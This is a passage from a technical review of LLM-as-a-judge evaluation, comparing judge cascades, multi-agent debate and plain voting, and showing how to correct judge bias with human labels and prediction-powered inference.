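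On difficult maths, code or logic, the cascade sends most items to the strong, costly judge. In the live test on the new item sets, it cut the cost by a quarter but saved almost no time. A team with modest volumes of such items might prefer to use the strong judge for everything and avoid maintaining a threshold.

A team also needs labels for its own items, around 100 for each kind of task under the stricter rule above, and new ones whenever the task or the first judge changes. The team can use the same labels to check whether a cheaper single judge is good enough. If the cheaper judge matches the expensive one on those labels, as JEV did on RewardBench, dropping the expensive judge is the simplest way to save money.

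A cascade accepts confident verdicts without a second opinion, so its results don't show how many of them are wrong. People have to check a random sample of the accepted verdicts to estimate the error rate. If they check 300 and find no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

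## Whether discussion improves on a plain vote

Once a team has picked out its doubtful items, it can have several judges vote on them separately or read one another's reasons before voting. Discussion helps when one judge notices an invented figure that the others missed and points it out to them. In a plain vote, the others would outvote that judge. Discussion does harm when a judge makes a confident false objection and persuades others who would have voted correctly.

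Both can happen in the same system, so what matters is how often each does. Suppose a vote is right on a share *a* of items. If discussion corrects a share *c* of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − a·s

If a vote is right 80% of the time, correcting a fifth of its wrong verdicts adds four percentage points of accuracy, but overturning one in twenty of its right verdicts cancels that gain. To improve on the vote, discussion must therefore be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one. If the vote is right 90% of the time, discussion must be more than nine times as likely to do so.

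### Votes before and after a debate

Most debates end in a vote, so when a debate beats a single judge, the gain may come from the vote rather than the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the two effects by comparing a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote taken after they have read one another's answers.

Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, common sense and human preferences. In each round of debate, every copy read all the latest answers, then answered again.

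| Model | Single answer | Vote of five | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate did worse on average than the plain vote, even though it used at least three times as many calls. The vote took five calls per question, while two rounds of debate took 15 and five rounds took 30. Results were similar when each agent read only some of the others' responses, and much worse when a central agent combined the responses. With a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, the vote and the debate scored almost the same on the two benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried.

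For the smaller Qwen model, however, the whole gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Voting also worked best on maths in Liu's experiments, but judging is more like answering a multiple-choice question. Qwen's debate matched or slightly beat its vote on all four multiple-choice sets, while Llama's debate lost to the vote on three of them. The overall averages therefore overstate the case against using debate for judging, though they give no reason to expect much benefit from it.

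One of the seven benchmarks, HH-RLHF, resembles judging because the model has to pick the reply that people preferred. On it, two rounds of debate scored 1.0 percentage point higher than the vote with Qwen and 2.7 points higher with Llama. The published scores are consistent with a sample of 300 pairs, so those leads would be three and eight pairs. Both methods scored close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve, so the result is very weak evidence about either method.

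Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different roles, as ChatEval does. On medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a plain vote. On school maths, a team that included a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% with a plain vote. In ChatEval's own test, discussion helped only when the roles differed, but different roles weren't enough to make it help in the maths debates.

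### Debate as drawing from an urn

Choi and colleagues explain why debate adds so little by modelling each agent's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After reading a round of answers, it adds one ball for each answer, in that answer's colour.

Suppose five agents each have an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, which gives each agent a 60% chance of answering correctly. After a round, each agent adds one ball to its urn for every answer given. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each urn then holds six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one, and the chance stays at 60%. If four answers are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible rounds, it remains 60%.

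Choi and colleagues prove that if an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, then its belief is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present value.

If five agents are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they read one another's answers once before voting, the majority is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but they make more of their mistakes together because they have all read the same answers.

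The model leaves out the persuasive force of good reasons, which is the main thing that supporters of debate believe in. An agent in the model responds only to how many others gave each answer, so a careful proof counts the same as a bare guess. The theorem therefore assumes that reasons carry no weight and can't be used to show it. Choi and colleagues' measurements are better evidence on that point. The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed essentially flat from round to round, so the agents seem to have introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

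The urn model doesn't explain every result. After three rounds, Qwen's vote on arithmetic was right only 67% of the time, although a single agent scored 81%. Under the urn model, even agents that had come to agree on everything would still be right about 81% of the time. Something besides lost independence must have lowered accuracy, perhaps the difficulty a small language model has with a prompt full of other agents' working.

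Choi and colleagues then looked for ways to steer debate towards correct answers. In one, a program with access to the answer key locked each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate. Part of that gain is automatic, because an agent that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will eventually pick the right one. A rule that needs no answer key, in which agents keep any answer that matches the majority, reached 76.3% after two rounds, which is clearly better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

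### Does discussion make a judge more consistent?

Feng and colleagues tested judges directly, without human labels. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the hard set. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 15 pairs and 30 verdicts per question.

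SAGE's first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. If this happens on three of the 15 pairs, the score is 0.2. The second measure, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in both orders, the two verdicts on one of those pairs have to change.

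The second measure adds little to the first. Each pair with an unstable verdict needs at least one change, so the second score must be at least 15 times the first, and in practice it is only slightly higher than that. On the hard set, Qwen 3 4B scored 0.388 on the first measure and 6.078 on the second, where the minimum possible was 5.82 (15 × 0.388). Judges rarely have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Nearly all of their inconsistency comes from verdicts that change between the two orders, so the figures below use only the first measure.

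Among 13 models, those with less stable verdicts tended to make more errors on benchmarks with known answers. The rank correlation between instability and errors was 0.80 on LLMBar and 0.89 on RewardBench 2.

Panels that voted without discussion were slightly more stable than their best members. A panel of three strong models scored 0.067 on the easy set and 0.245 on the hard one, where lower scores are more stable, compared with 0.072 and 0.250 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. A panel of three weaker models scored 0.116 and 0.400, compared with 0.133 and 0.415 for its best member.

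Feng and colleagues also ran ChatEval with three agents (Critic, Psychologist and Scientist) speaking one by one for two rounds. Lower scores are better:

| Judge model | Set | Single judge, verdict only | Single judge with explanation | ChatEval debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | Easy | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.334 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Hard | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.651 |
| Qwen 3 30B | Easy | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.261 |
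| Qwen 3 30B | Hard | 0.649 | 0.413 | 0.518 |

Feng and colleagues report that debate improved stability in one case, from 0.649 to 0.518 (lower is more stable) with Qwen 3 30B on the hard set. But the baselines in that comparison match their results for a judge that gives its verdict without an explanation. ChatEval's agents explain themselves, so a judge that writes an explanation is a fairer baseline. That judge scored 0.413, and compared with this baseline, debate is less stable in all four cases.

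Feng and colleagues also tried cutting the debate from two rounds to one, replacing the Psychologist role with General Public, and having the agents speak simultaneously. Every version was still less consistent than the single judge.

One of their transcripts shows how an error can spread. Two answers explained tektites, glassy stones that form when a meteorite hits the ground. Alice spoke first and said Assistant A was wrong to mention the Chicxulub impact in Mexico because it had produced no tektites. Geologists do link tektites to that impact. Bob agreed with Alice and praised Assistant B's clear structure, and Carol agreed with both. Nobody checked Alice's claim, the judges repeated their views in the second round, and the group chose B even though A was the right choice.

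Alice hadn't read anyone else's opinion when she made the mistake, so a single judge might have made it too. But the debate may have kept Bob and Carol from forming their own opinions. After Alice's message, they wrote as if her claim were settled, though we can't know how they would have voted alone.

A change that takes much less computation improved stability. When the judge first wrote a rubric for each question and then used it for every pair of answers, the first measure fell by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. This adds one call per question, and each rubric is used for 30 verdicts. Feng and colleagues think the rubric helps because judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next.

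### A critic that has to disagree

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed a simpler debate between two LLM judges, General Public and Critic, round by round. General Public scores two answers, Critic objects and gives its own scores, and General Public then keeps or revises its verdict. This repeats for three rounds, and General Public gives the final verdict.

The researchers ran each item once with a normal prompt and once with a change that shouldn't affect the verdict, then counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the answers, padded one of them, told the judge that most people preferred one of them, or asked it to reason before judging. These are the results for swapped answers on 480 pairs from MT-Bench, where higher is better:

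| Judge | Critic | No debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Same model | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | GPT-4o mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Same model | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen 1.5 32B, modified to ignore order | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 |

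With ordinary critics, consistency fell after the first round for every judge-critic pairing and for all four prompt changes, and further rounds did not restore it.

For the last row, Ma and colleagues modified the critic's internals so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it, and the judge became more consistent than it had been alone. So a judge can pick up a critic's strengths through discussion as well as its weaknesses. But the modified critic didn't always help. On a second dataset, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.823 without debate to 0.788 after three rounds with the same critic.

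Ma and colleagues also tried a method without back-and-forth, in which several models judge the item separately and a final judge reads their verdicts and reasons before giving its own. With GPT-4o mini as the final judge and verdicts from four models, consistency under swapping rose from 0.793 to 0.819 on MT-Bench and from 0.793 to 0.854 on the second dataset. The method avoided most of the damage that debate caused, but across all the settings and all four changes it was still slightly less consistent than a single judge, usually by less than two points.

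### What consistency can and cannot settle

Supporters of debate have good replies to these two studies. Ma and colleagues encouraged the critic to give a different judgment from General Public's. A critic instructed this way will challenge right verdicts as readily as wrong ones, and a judge that sometimes gives way will abandon some of both. A critic that was free to agree might do less harm.

The models were also weak by current standards. Feng and colleagues ran ChatEval on models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the larger one uses only about 3 billion of them at a time. In another of their transcripts, a judge named Bob says he agrees with Bob. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger and its consistency fell just as sharply, so small size can't be the whole explanation. But neither study tested a debate among models as capable as those teams now use as judges.

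The most serious reply is that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both of SAGE's measures. Neither study separates bias from random variation, which Lukassen and colleagues did by repeating unchanged prompts. A debate has more chances to introduce random variation because each message depends on the ones before it. In Ma and colleagues' results, consistency fell for all four changes to the prompt, as it would if debate added randomness.

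Averaging several debates would reduce only the random part. Debating each pair in both orders, as ChatEval usually does, would also remove some of the order effect that SAGE counts. So the two studies show that a single debated verdict is less repeatable than one from a single judge, but not whether it is less accurate. Because a debated verdict is less repeatable and costs several times as much, it has to be more accurate to be worth using, and neither study found that it was.

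### Listening to advocates and conferring with other judges

"Debate" covers two different activities. In D3, advocates argue and then jurors vote separately. Going from one juror to five added 8.8 points. In ChatEval, the agents that argue are also the judges. A judge might benefit from reading both sides of a case and still do badly when it has to agree with other judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, about a little-known subject, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. In some conditions, they then deliberated or voted with other judges.

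Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with one expert who argued for a single side barely changed it. Results for LLM judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although a fall of that size could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

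One possible reason is that the LLM judges already knew most of the facts. People started below 50%, so they had more to learn from the debaters. If so, debate should also help most in ordinary judging when the advocates can point out something the judge would have missed.

To study disagreement within a panel, Carro and colleagues told some LLM judges to start from a correct general belief about the subject and others to start from a false one. They then followed panels of three judges, all Claude Sonnet 4, through the debate and the deliberation:

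| Assigned belief | Before the debate | After reading it | After deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| False | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |

The judges with correct beliefs gained about six points after listening to the debate, then lost twelve after deliberating with one another. The judges with false beliefs moved the opposite way at each step, and overall accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout. The debate strengthened the belief each judge already had, and deliberation brought the judges' views closer together again. The results therefore don't show that advocates help LLM judges and that fellow judges undo the benefit.

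Panels of judges were less accurate when they had to reach a consensus than when they voted. In the consensus panels, group accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after deliberation. Separate panels that voted after the debate reached 53.8%, or 55.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Both voting results were significantly better than forced consensus.

Discussion didn't help people much either. In one condition, their accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it with one another. When Carro and colleagues instead combined people's separate answers, weighted by confidence, the group decision was right 65.3% of the time.

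The best result for deliberation came from mixed panels. Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five models and gave them different demographic profiles. Deliberation raised the judges' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven Claude judges, average accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

This still doesn't show that discussion beats a vote. Suppose five of seven judges are right about an item. The panel's average accuracy is 71%, and it rises to 100% if the other two switch to the majority's answer. A majority vote would have picked the right answer without discussion. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in the mixed panels, so some or all of the six-point gain may come from judges joining a majority that was already right.

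The task also differs from ordinary judging, such as comparing two pieces of advice, where the judge has no assigned belief to defend and often no fact to settle the question. Here the judges had to decide which of two factual statements was true, and were told to answer from an assigned point of view while remaining open to good arguments. Some of the changes may therefore reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

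### When judges follow the majority

Deliberation increased agreement among the judges partly because some in the minority switched to the majority's answer. In the three-judge Claude panels, judges who disagreed with the majority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

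Some conformity is reasonable. If two equally good judges disagree with a third, the third is more likely to be wrong. But a program can count votes for free, so paying for discussion makes sense only if minority judges give way more readily when they are wrong than when they are right. Carro and colleagues measured this:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a wrong belief | Minority judges who gave up a correct belief |
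|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 17.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven Claude judges | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 25.8% | 18.7% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 27.8% | 11.1% |

In the Claude panels, minority judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with correct beliefs had reported more confidence. In the mixed panels, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often, clearly with seven judges and less certainly with three. This is some of the best evidence that discussion can move judges toward the correct answer, and not just toward the majority's. The reason may be that different models notice different flaws in a bad argument. But some models may also abandon an assigned false belief more easily than Claude Sonnet 4 does, which would produce the same pattern even if the discussion didn't help.

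Logic puzzles show the same problem more clearly because an agent can check any argument against the clues. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), agents work out whether each character always lies, always tells the truth or may do either, discussing one character at a time. Majority pressure made agents less likely to correct an error independently, though the more effective teams did overturn a wrong consensus. The strength of the individual models and the variety within the team mattered most. Changing the order of discussion or showing agents one another's confidence made little difference.

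A claim of consensus may even mislead a judge that works alone. In *The Formalism Trap* (Shehata and Li, 2026), models solved problems under pressure from simulated peers, and other models judged their reasoning. The judges sometimes praised the evidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, especially when it echoed the supposed consensus. The strength of the link between echoing the consensus and receiving praise is uncertain, because the model that labelled the reasoning could also see the judges' marks.

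### An experiment that could settle the dispute

No study described here compares a debate with a vote of equal cost, using current models, on judging tasks with reliable labels. In the tests by Choi and colleagues and by Hu, Tan and colleagues, the debates used more calls than the votes.

At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, the three-agent debate in the earlier cost example costs 8.1 cents per verdict and a vote of seven judges costs 7.7 cents, so the debate should be compared with a vote of seven rather than three. Caching would change both costs, so researchers would need to match the methods on what they are actually billed.

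Two further methods, at the same cost, would show where any advantage came from:

| Method | What its comparison with debate would test |
|---|---|
| Vote of seven | Whether discussion is worth more than extra votes |
| Agents that see one another's verdicts but not their reasons | Whether arguments add anything to a head count |
| One judge that reads several separate verdicts and their reasons | Whether replying to one another adds anything to reading |

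Each method should run once with copies of one model and once with different models, since the benefit of discussion may depend on whether the models differ. The critic should be free to agree. The single judge and the voters need the same carefully written criteria as the debaters, because a poor baseline prompt probably accounts for much of the gain reported for D3.

The test items should include maths, code and factual questions, where one answer is objectively better, as well as ordinary requests, each labelled by several people. The researchers should record each agent's verdict before it reads the others'. They could then count, for each kind of item, how many wrong verdicts the discussion corrected and how many right ones it overturned.

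The test would have to be much larger than ChatEval's 80 questions. If debate is two points more accurate than another method, and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of items, a test would need about 2,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running all four methods on 2,000 items, with both kinds of team, would cost about $1,300 at eight cents per verdict. If every call used another 1,000 tokens of private reasoning, as many current models might, the total would be about $3,200. Public benchmarks already supply many of the labels, so the expense is small compared with what a company could spend on debated verdicts in a single day.

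If debate beat the vote of seven on checkable items when the judges were different models, a team would have good reason to use it for its hardest cases. If, in the second comparison, agents that saw only the others' verdicts did as well as agents that read the arguments, the urn model would be roughly right, and a better debate prompt would be unlikely to help.

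## When a cheaper judge on more items gives a better measurement

Even if debate produces more accurate verdicts, a team might learn more by spending the money on judging more questions. A team choosing between two versions of a model needs to know which version wins more often, not which gave the better answer to a particular question. A less accurate judge can identify the overall winner if it grades enough questions.

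### Trading accuracy for quantity

Suppose system A gives the better answer on 55% of questions and system B on 45%, a margin of ten points. A judge that is right 80% of the time, and errs equally often in both directions, will pick A on

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 53%

of questions and B on 47%, so the margin shrinks to six points. In general, a judge with accuracy *a* turns a true margin *d* into an expected margin of (2a − 1)d. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, derive the same factor for two classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes) scored against unreliable labels.

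The observed margin also varies by chance. Over *n* questions, its standard error is about 1/√n when the systems are close. Dividing the expected margin by the standard error gives

(2a − 1) × d × √n

and the larger this number, the better the chance of detecting the difference. Halving 2a − 1 therefore quadruples the number of questions the team needs.

On a fixed budget, a judge that costs *k* times as much can judge only 1/k as many questions. If the cheap judge's accuracy is a₁ and the costly one's is a₂, the costly judge gives the better comparison only if

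k < ((2a₂ − 1) / (2a₁ − 1))²

The table applies this to D3's published results on MT-Bench. The last column gives the tokens needed for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point margin, which requires the number above to reach about 2.8.

| Method | Human agreement | 2a − 1 | Break-even cost | Tokens per verdict, relative to single judge | Tokens to detect the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 0.450 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 million |
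| ChatEval | 78.2% | 0.564 | 1.57 | 3.3 | 6.9 million |
| MORE | 85.1% | 0.702 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 million |
| SAMRE | 86.3% | 0.726 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 6.9 million |

All three multi-agent methods exceed their break-even token use. The single judge needs about 3,900 comparisons, while SAMRE needs only 1,500, but the single judge uses less than half as many tokens in total.

These figures favor debate. When labels are evenly split and errors are balanced, 2a − 1 equals Cohen's kappa. Harrasse and colleagues report kappas of 0.45 for the single judge, 0.52 for ChatEval, 0.58 for MORE and 0.60 for SAMRE. Using these kappas in place of 2a − 1 lowers the three break-even costs to about 1.3, 1.7 and 1.8 times the cost of the single judge. The token counts are probably too low as well, since a full MORE verdict would cost roughly 14 times as much as one single-judge call, or eight times with caching. With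 the accuracies in the 2024 version of the paper (85% for the single judge and 88% for MORE), MORE's break-even cost would be 1.18 times that of the single judge.

The same reasoning applies to votes. If three independent judges are each right with probability *q*, taking their majority multiplies 2q − 1 by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. To break even, the vote could cost at most 2.25 times as much as one judge, but it costs three times as much. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for any odd number of votes, given a large enough budget. Their numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception at smaller budgets.

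The theorem assumes that every label costs the same. In the earlier cost example, three samples from one judge cost 1.9 times as much as one if the provider bills the input only once. For a judge that is right 72.5% of the time, three independent votes would break even at 1.96 times the cost of one, so they would be barely worth the money. But repeated votes from one model are far from independent. Allocating repeat calls by variance, as in *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, makes more sense when each item's own score matters.

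### When the rule fails

The break-even rule assumes that errors don't favour one system. Suppose that A is still better on 55% of questions, but the judge recognises A's better answers 77% of the time and B's 83% of the time. It will pick A on

0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.17 = 50%

of questions, and the true lead disappears. With a slightly larger imbalance, B would appear to win, and more questions would only make the wrong result look more certain. This is a realistic danger. The imbalance here lowers A's share of wins by three points, while Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured their own model family by 6.7.

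Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. System X gets the same 80 right plus five more, and system Y gets the same 80 plus ten more. The judge marks each of these extra right answers wrong because it differs from the judge's own. X therefore scores 95 and Y scores 90, although X actually got 85 right and Y got 90.

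Even a judge that agrees with people on 85% of items can overrate or underrate a system by up to 15 points. Without further assumptions, a team comparing two systems could therefore trust only gaps of more than 30 points.

The rule also assumes that new items cost nothing. If producing an item costs *g*, including the two systems' answers, the ratio that has to stay below break-even is

(g + cost of the better judge) / (g + cost of the cheaper judge)

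At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, a three-agent debate costs 8.1 cents per verdict and a single judge costs 1.1 cents. If debate brought the improvement shown for ChatEval in the table, it would be worth the extra money once each item cost more than about 11 cents to produce. A pair of chat replies usually costs less than that, but two agents that each spend an hour writing software cost far more. Judging is a small part of the total cost of testing such agents, so the most accurate judge available is probably worth buying.

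When a test has a fixed number of questions, spending more on judging can only improve the judge's accuracy, which may not make the measurement precise enough. With 80 questions, the margin has a standard error of 11 points even if the judge is perfect.

Finally, some verdicts, such as a decision to block a reply, need to be right individually. The better judge is then worth using if its extra cost per verdict is less than its gain in accuracy times the cost of an error. Paying 7 cents more per verdict for a gain of 5.7 percentage points comes to $1.23 per corrected verdict, which would be cheap for medical advice but expensive for a restaurant suggestion.

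A training reward also applies to one sample at a time, but random mistakes partly cancel over many samples, so more samples still help somewhat. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned models on five classification tasks, pricing weak labels at 10 cents and good ones at $1. Weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, good labels alone above $1,024, and a mixture in between. A company that trains on many verdicts therefore has more reason to pay for good ones than a company that only compares two models.

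### Correcting a judge's errors with human labels

Scoring more items can't remove a judge's systematic error, but a small set of human labels can correct the average for it. Subtracting a known bias without labels, such as a preference for length, can make the measurement worse when longer answers really are better by the standard in use. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. Correcting for length lowered the share of the top two answers that the method found from 0.58 to 0.52.

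Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It uses two rates, which the team estimates by comparing the judge with people on the labelled items. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all answers, the corrected score is

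(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of the answers from a system that is right half the time. The correction formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.5, the true score. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the judge accepts 84% of the answers, and the formula gives 0.9. Without the correction, the 40-point gap between the two systems looks like 24 points.

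Real judges can be much more lopsided. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models accepted valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. With rates of 96% and 25%, a true gap of 20 points between two systems would look like about four. The better system would still come first, as long as the judge made each kind of error equally often for both.

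The correction makes the score less precise, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies every chance error, including errors in the two estimated rates. For a true score θ, *n* judged answers, and human labels on m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In the example, 10,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind give a 95% margin of error of 9.1 points. Human scores on 200 random answers, without the judge, would have given a margin of 6.9 points.

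So the correction can be worse than having no judge. If both rates are equal and the true score is 50%, the correction beats human scoring with the same number of labels only when the judge is right more than 85.4% of the time. If the true score is 90%, the threshold is about 93%.

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels. It reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models, and the confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But the intervals extended 9 to 13 points on either side, which is too wide to separate closely matched models.

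### Prediction-powered inference

The same labels do more good if the team also uses them as direct evidence of the score. Prediction-powered inference does this by starting with the judge's average on unlabelled items and adding its average error on labelled ones:

judge's average on unlabelled items + average of (human score − judge's score) on labelled items

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it accepts 120 (60%) and people accept 100 (50%). The judge's acceptance rate is ten percentage points too high, so we estimate that people would accept 60 − 10 = 50% of the unlabelled answers.

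For *N* unlabelled and *n* labelled items, the variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

The first term becomes small when the judge sees many items. The second depends on how closely the judge follows people from item to item, and with a poor judge it can exceed the variance of the human scores alone. A weighted version avoids this by averaging the estimate with the plain human score, giving the judge less weight the less it correlates with people. These are the results for the example:

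| Use of 200 human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction from error rates | ±9.1 points |
| Human scores alone | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.1 points |
| Weighted version | ±5.5 points |

With the weighted version, 200 labels do the work of about 315.

The correction from error rates is still useful when the labels come from a different mix of answers, such as last month's. Suppose 75% of last month's answers were correct. The example judge would also have accepted 75% of them, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel at that level. Prediction-powered inference would therefore make no correction. If the true score has since fallen to 50%, the judge would accept 60% of answers, and prediction-powered inference would leave that figure unchanged, while the error-rate formula would correct it to 50%.

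That holds only if the judge's two error rates haven't changed, which is a strong assumption for a new model. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler, so the judge may catch fewer of them. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for different groups, such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows a judge's reliability to vary between kinds of output. Neither approach can replace new labels if the new model makes mistakes that earlier models didn't.

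### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

The benefit of prediction-powered inference depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human ones. Even with unlimited judge calls, the human labels can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the system is right, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then save at most half the human labels.

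Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a judge checking all 1,000 also makes 50 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it flags all 50 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 50 right ones. Even then, only half the flagged answers are wrong, so people still have to find out which. Here ρ² is 0.47, and human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 1.9 times as many labels would alone.

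The result applies when scores are either right or wrong, estimates are correct on average, labelled items are chosen at random, and the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities.

The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as the task itself. Checking an answer against a reference or running a program's tests can be much easier than producing the answer, and then a judge can save more labels. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could in principle reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter.

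In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, right-or-wrong scores from a judge cut the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some systems but never reached it. Those judges are old, and a strong current model could save more labels when it grades a small, cheap model. But when a company tests a new model that is better than any available judge, human labels remain a large part of the cost.

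### Dividing a budget between judges and people

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many items a team should send to a costly rater, which may be a person or a stronger model. If the cheap rater costs *c* and the costly one *C*, the best share is

√[(c/C) × E/(V − E)]

where *V* is the variance of the costly ratings and *E* is the cheap rater's mean squared error in predicting them. If *E* is nearly as large as *V*, the cheap rater isn't worth using.

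In the running example, people accept 75% of the answers that the judge passes and 12.5% of those it fails. Using these shares as the judge's scores gives an *E* of 0.156, while *V* is 0.25. If a human label costs $5 and a judge verdict costs 1.1 cents, people should label about 6% of the items. The total cost is then a third lower than with human labels alone at the same precision. glide-py's *Cost estimates available* documents a tool for this calculation.

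A more accurate judge is easier to justify here than in the first comparison because it reduces the number of expensive human labels. The estimates below use the accuracies that D3 reports for ChatEval and a single judge, and assume balanced errors, evenly matched systems and the best split for each. At $5 per label, using the single judge costs 16% less than a human-only evaluation, and using the three-agent debate costs 19% less. The debate is cheaper than the single judge when a label costs more than about $2.80. Expert labels often cost more than that, but the extra saving is small, and a stronger single judge might provide it for less.

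Angelopoulos and colleagues also set each item's chance of a costly rating in proportion to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that item. To keep the average unbiased, they weight each correction by the inverse of that chance, so a correction counts five times if its item had a one in five chance of a costly rating. Unlike in a cascade, even the cheap rater's confident verdicts have some chance of being checked, so the estimate can account for confident errors.

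They tested the method on GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1, using a small fine-tuned model as the cheap rater and the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash as the costly one. The method reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget that Gemini alone needed. Choosing items by expected error was little better than choosing them at random, because the cheap rater's estimates of its own uncertainty varied too little and weren't very accurate. The result estimates the verdicts Gemini would have given on every item, so Gemini's biases remain.

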